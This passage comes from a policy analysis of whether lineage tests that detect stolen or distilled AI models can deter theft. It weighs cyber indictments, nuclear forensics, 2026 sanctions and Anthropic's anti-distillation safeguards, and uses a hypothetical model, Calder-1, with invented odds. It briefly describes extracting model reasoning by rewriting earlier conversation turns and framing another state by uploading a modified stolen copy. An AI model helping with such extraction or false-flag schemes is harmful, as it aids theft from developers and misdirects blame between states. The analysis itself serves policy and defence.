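Hinck and Maurer counted 24 American cases since 2014 against 93 foreigners whom they linked to state-backed hacking or influence operations. Police had arrested only 6% of them. Investigators had become good at detection, but the chance of punishment, and so the expected penalty, stayed low. James Lewis, a cybersecurity expert quoted by OODA Loop (2024), explained the result: "You know it's them, and they know you're not going to do anything".

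*The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (Goldsmith and Williams, 2018) argued that US indictments of Chinese hackers had not worked. Williams later wrote for Brookings that if deterrence was the aim, the charges looked like "a spectacular failure". According to TechTarget, the security company CrowdStrike found in 2019 that state hacking groups showed no sign of slowing down after prosecutors charged their members. These critics cannot count the attacks that the charges prevented, so they can show that deterrence was incomplete but not that it was absent.

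According to a Carnegie Endowment (2019) analysis, arrests are rare, but charges may discourage individual hackers from working for certain governments. The contractors in Hinck and Maurer's cases seem more vulnerable to charges than the officers. Boyusec, a Chinese company, disbanded a month after prosecutors unsealed charges against three of its employees. Karim Baratov, a hacker in Canada who had helped Russian intelligence officers break into Yahoo accounts, went to prison in the United States.

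Publishing the evidence also has drawbacks. FCW's *DOJ official says 'name and shame' is one piece of the puzzle* (2019) reports criticism that detailed charges help other states work out how American investigators got their information. A state could also study a published lineage finding to prepare a better disguise, although weight comparisons remain nearly as effective when the method is public.

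### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear forensics is meant to deter states from supplying nuclear weapons or material. Analysts can sometimes tell where uranium or plutonium came from by its isotopes and impurities, so a government that gave terrorists a bomb could not count on staying anonymous. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, President Bush said the United States would hold North Korea "fully accountable" if it passed weapons or material to others. In 2008 his national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, extended the threat to any state that helped terrorists get weapons of mass destruction.

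The threat is credible because most factors in the formula would be close to 1. Everyone would know a bomb had gone off, and the victim would certainly investigate and almost certainly act. The expected penalty would then depend mainly on whether investigators could identify the supplier, so better forensics could make a large difference. With a stolen model, the other factors are small, which limits how much a better test can achieve.

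Even in the nuclear case, forensics may add little. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2013 that investigators would usually find the supplier by first finding the terrorists. In the decade of attacks they examined, investigators had identified the perpetrators of 97% of those that killed at least ten people in the United States or a major ally. Few states sponsor terrorists and fewer still have nuclear material, so there would be few suspects. The theft of a model would have more suspects, since many states and companies want frontier weights.

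Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations has criticised threats of retaliation that also cover accidental leaks. A country that expects retaliation for losing uranium has a reason to hide the loss, which makes the uranium harder to recover. Calder would have the same reason to hide the theft of Calder-1 if its government punished every leak. A government that wants early warnings should therefore penalise concealment more heavily than the leak.

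Tracing material to its origin can also lead investigators to blame the wrong party. In early 2005 American officials told Asian allies that North Korea had exported uranium to Libya. The Washington Post reported that, according to the intelligence, North Korea had supplied Pakistan, and Pakistan had sold the material to Libya. A lineage test has the same limitation, because it can connect Harbour to Calder-1 without identifying the middleman.

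### Threats and delays in 2026

US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions on 21 July, after the release of Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). By mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), and no such listing is known to have followed.

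*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved listing DeepSeek, the chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms in June, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* favours listing first and sanctions later, but warns that Beijing could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, and that the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths. Given this reluctance and the risk of retaliation, the invented 0.5 chance of action looks too high for large Chinese companies.

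In November, Commerce added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and six other firms in Southeast Asia to the Entity List, but for a different reason. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes Commerce as citing a "significant risk" that the firms would divert advanced chips, and notes that Commerce did not claim any diversion had happened. One of the seven is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

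Denial seems to have had more effect. In October Anthropic changed its service to make distillation harder, partly by stopping users from rewriting earlier turns of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by Zhou, the new safeguards cut the reasoning that distillers could extract by 90–99% and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts and began charging for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing useful. It warned that distillers would move to less protected services unless other providers did the same.

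Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion weights, in November but had not done so by late that month, Reuters reported in The Business Times. An unnamed source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and said the new American limits on overseas computing could push the launch into 2027. People familiar with Moonshot's plans said it expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost overseas computing altogether.

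The report relies on anonymous sources, and models of that size can run late for many reasons. Z.AI also released GLM-5.4 that week, which it built on an existing smaller model. The company says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models several times its size. If the sources are right about the cause of the delay, it slowed the company but didn't stop it from releasing a new model.

Z.AI's history also allows a rough comparison between punishment and denial. Commerce put the company (also known as Zhipu) on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping China's military modernise. In September 2026, American agencies still named it as one of six firms distilling American models. The listing was for other conduct, so it wasn't a direct test of whether punishment stops distillation, but it meant Washington could no longer threaten Z.AI with a listing.

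The computing limits can't deter distillation either, because they apply to companies headquartered in China whether or not they distill. They work by denying developers the computing power needed to train a student model. Neither the limits nor Anthropic's safeguards depend on detecting where a finished model came from. Better security at Calder would be the equivalent of those safeguards for stolen weights.

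### Firms and resellers

Detection is more likely to deter companies whose suppliers and customers can punish them without waiting for a government. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. Commerce took another 17 months to list it. If a neutral laboratory linked Harbour to Calder-1, a chip supplier or cloud company might drop Harbour's makers just as quickly.

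IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that an Entity List entry works partly by warning suppliers and cloud providers that dealing with the company is risky. It also argues that detection without credible enforcement won't change behaviour, since the accused companies presumably knew they were breaking the American developers' terms and did so because they expected trivial consequences. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 lets the president sanction both those who steal trade secrets and those who give significant support to the theft. IAPS suggests using it against the resellers that run networks of fraudulent accounts. No court has settled whether a model's answers count as trade secrets, but stolen weights fit the law's language much better.

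Government purchasing rules can also discourage the use of stolen models. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by ten named Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. According to Zhou, the ban would also cover models substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning, merging, quantization or distillation. The draft mostly concerns public models, not stolen ones, but a similar rule for stolen models would give every company that sells to the government a reason to check a model's lineage before building on it, because the company could lose a contract even if no one proved who copied the weights.

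Resellers can recover quickly, though. Just Security reports that Chinese technology companies have set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of a listing, and that distillers replaced banned accounts within hours. Penalties on the people who run these businesses would be harder to escape, because changing a person's identity is harder than renaming a company.

### Hidden models and false trails

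A tougher response could make thieves hide their models. Suppose governments raised the chance of action from 0.5 to 0.9, but thieves responded by keeping more models off the market, so that the chance of a stolen model surfacing fell from 0.3 to 0.1. The expected penalty would then drop from 7% of the full penalty to about 4%.

Whether that counts as failure depends on the purpose of the control. If Harbour stays hidden, it earns no money abroad and criminals can't download it, which helps a government worried about those risks. But hiding it doesn't keep Calder-1 from a foreign army, and the government would know less than before because its officials couldn't download the model and test it. British and American officials could measure Kimi K3's hacking abilities because anyone could download it. Thieves might also switch to distillation, which leaves no copied weights to find.

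A state could also use detection to frame another. In February 2018 hackers disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, using software that contained clues pointing to North Korea. Researchers found that some of the clues were forged, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. A state that had stolen Calder-1 wouldn't need to forge anything in the weights. It could upload a lightly modified copy from an account that appeared to belong to a laboratory in another country. The lineage test would correctly identify the model as derived from Calder's, and the public would blame the wrong state. If Calder had marked the stolen copy for a licensee, the mark would implicate the licensee as well.

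FireEye notes that people who plant false clues often make mistakes that expose them. Planting false clues by leaking the model would also remove the thief's advantage, since everyone could download the model and Calder would learn of the leak. The tactic would therefore appeal more to a state that wanted to start a quarrel than to one that wanted to use the model.

An accused state might instead attack the investigators. In April 2018, while the OPCW was investigating the Salisbury poisoning, Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers who had come to the Netherlands to spy on the organization. Hinck and Maurer take this as a sign that Russia cared about the investigation, but Russia responded with more hacking rather than restraint. A laboratory that tests models for governments should expect similar spying, especially if it holds a copy of the reference model.
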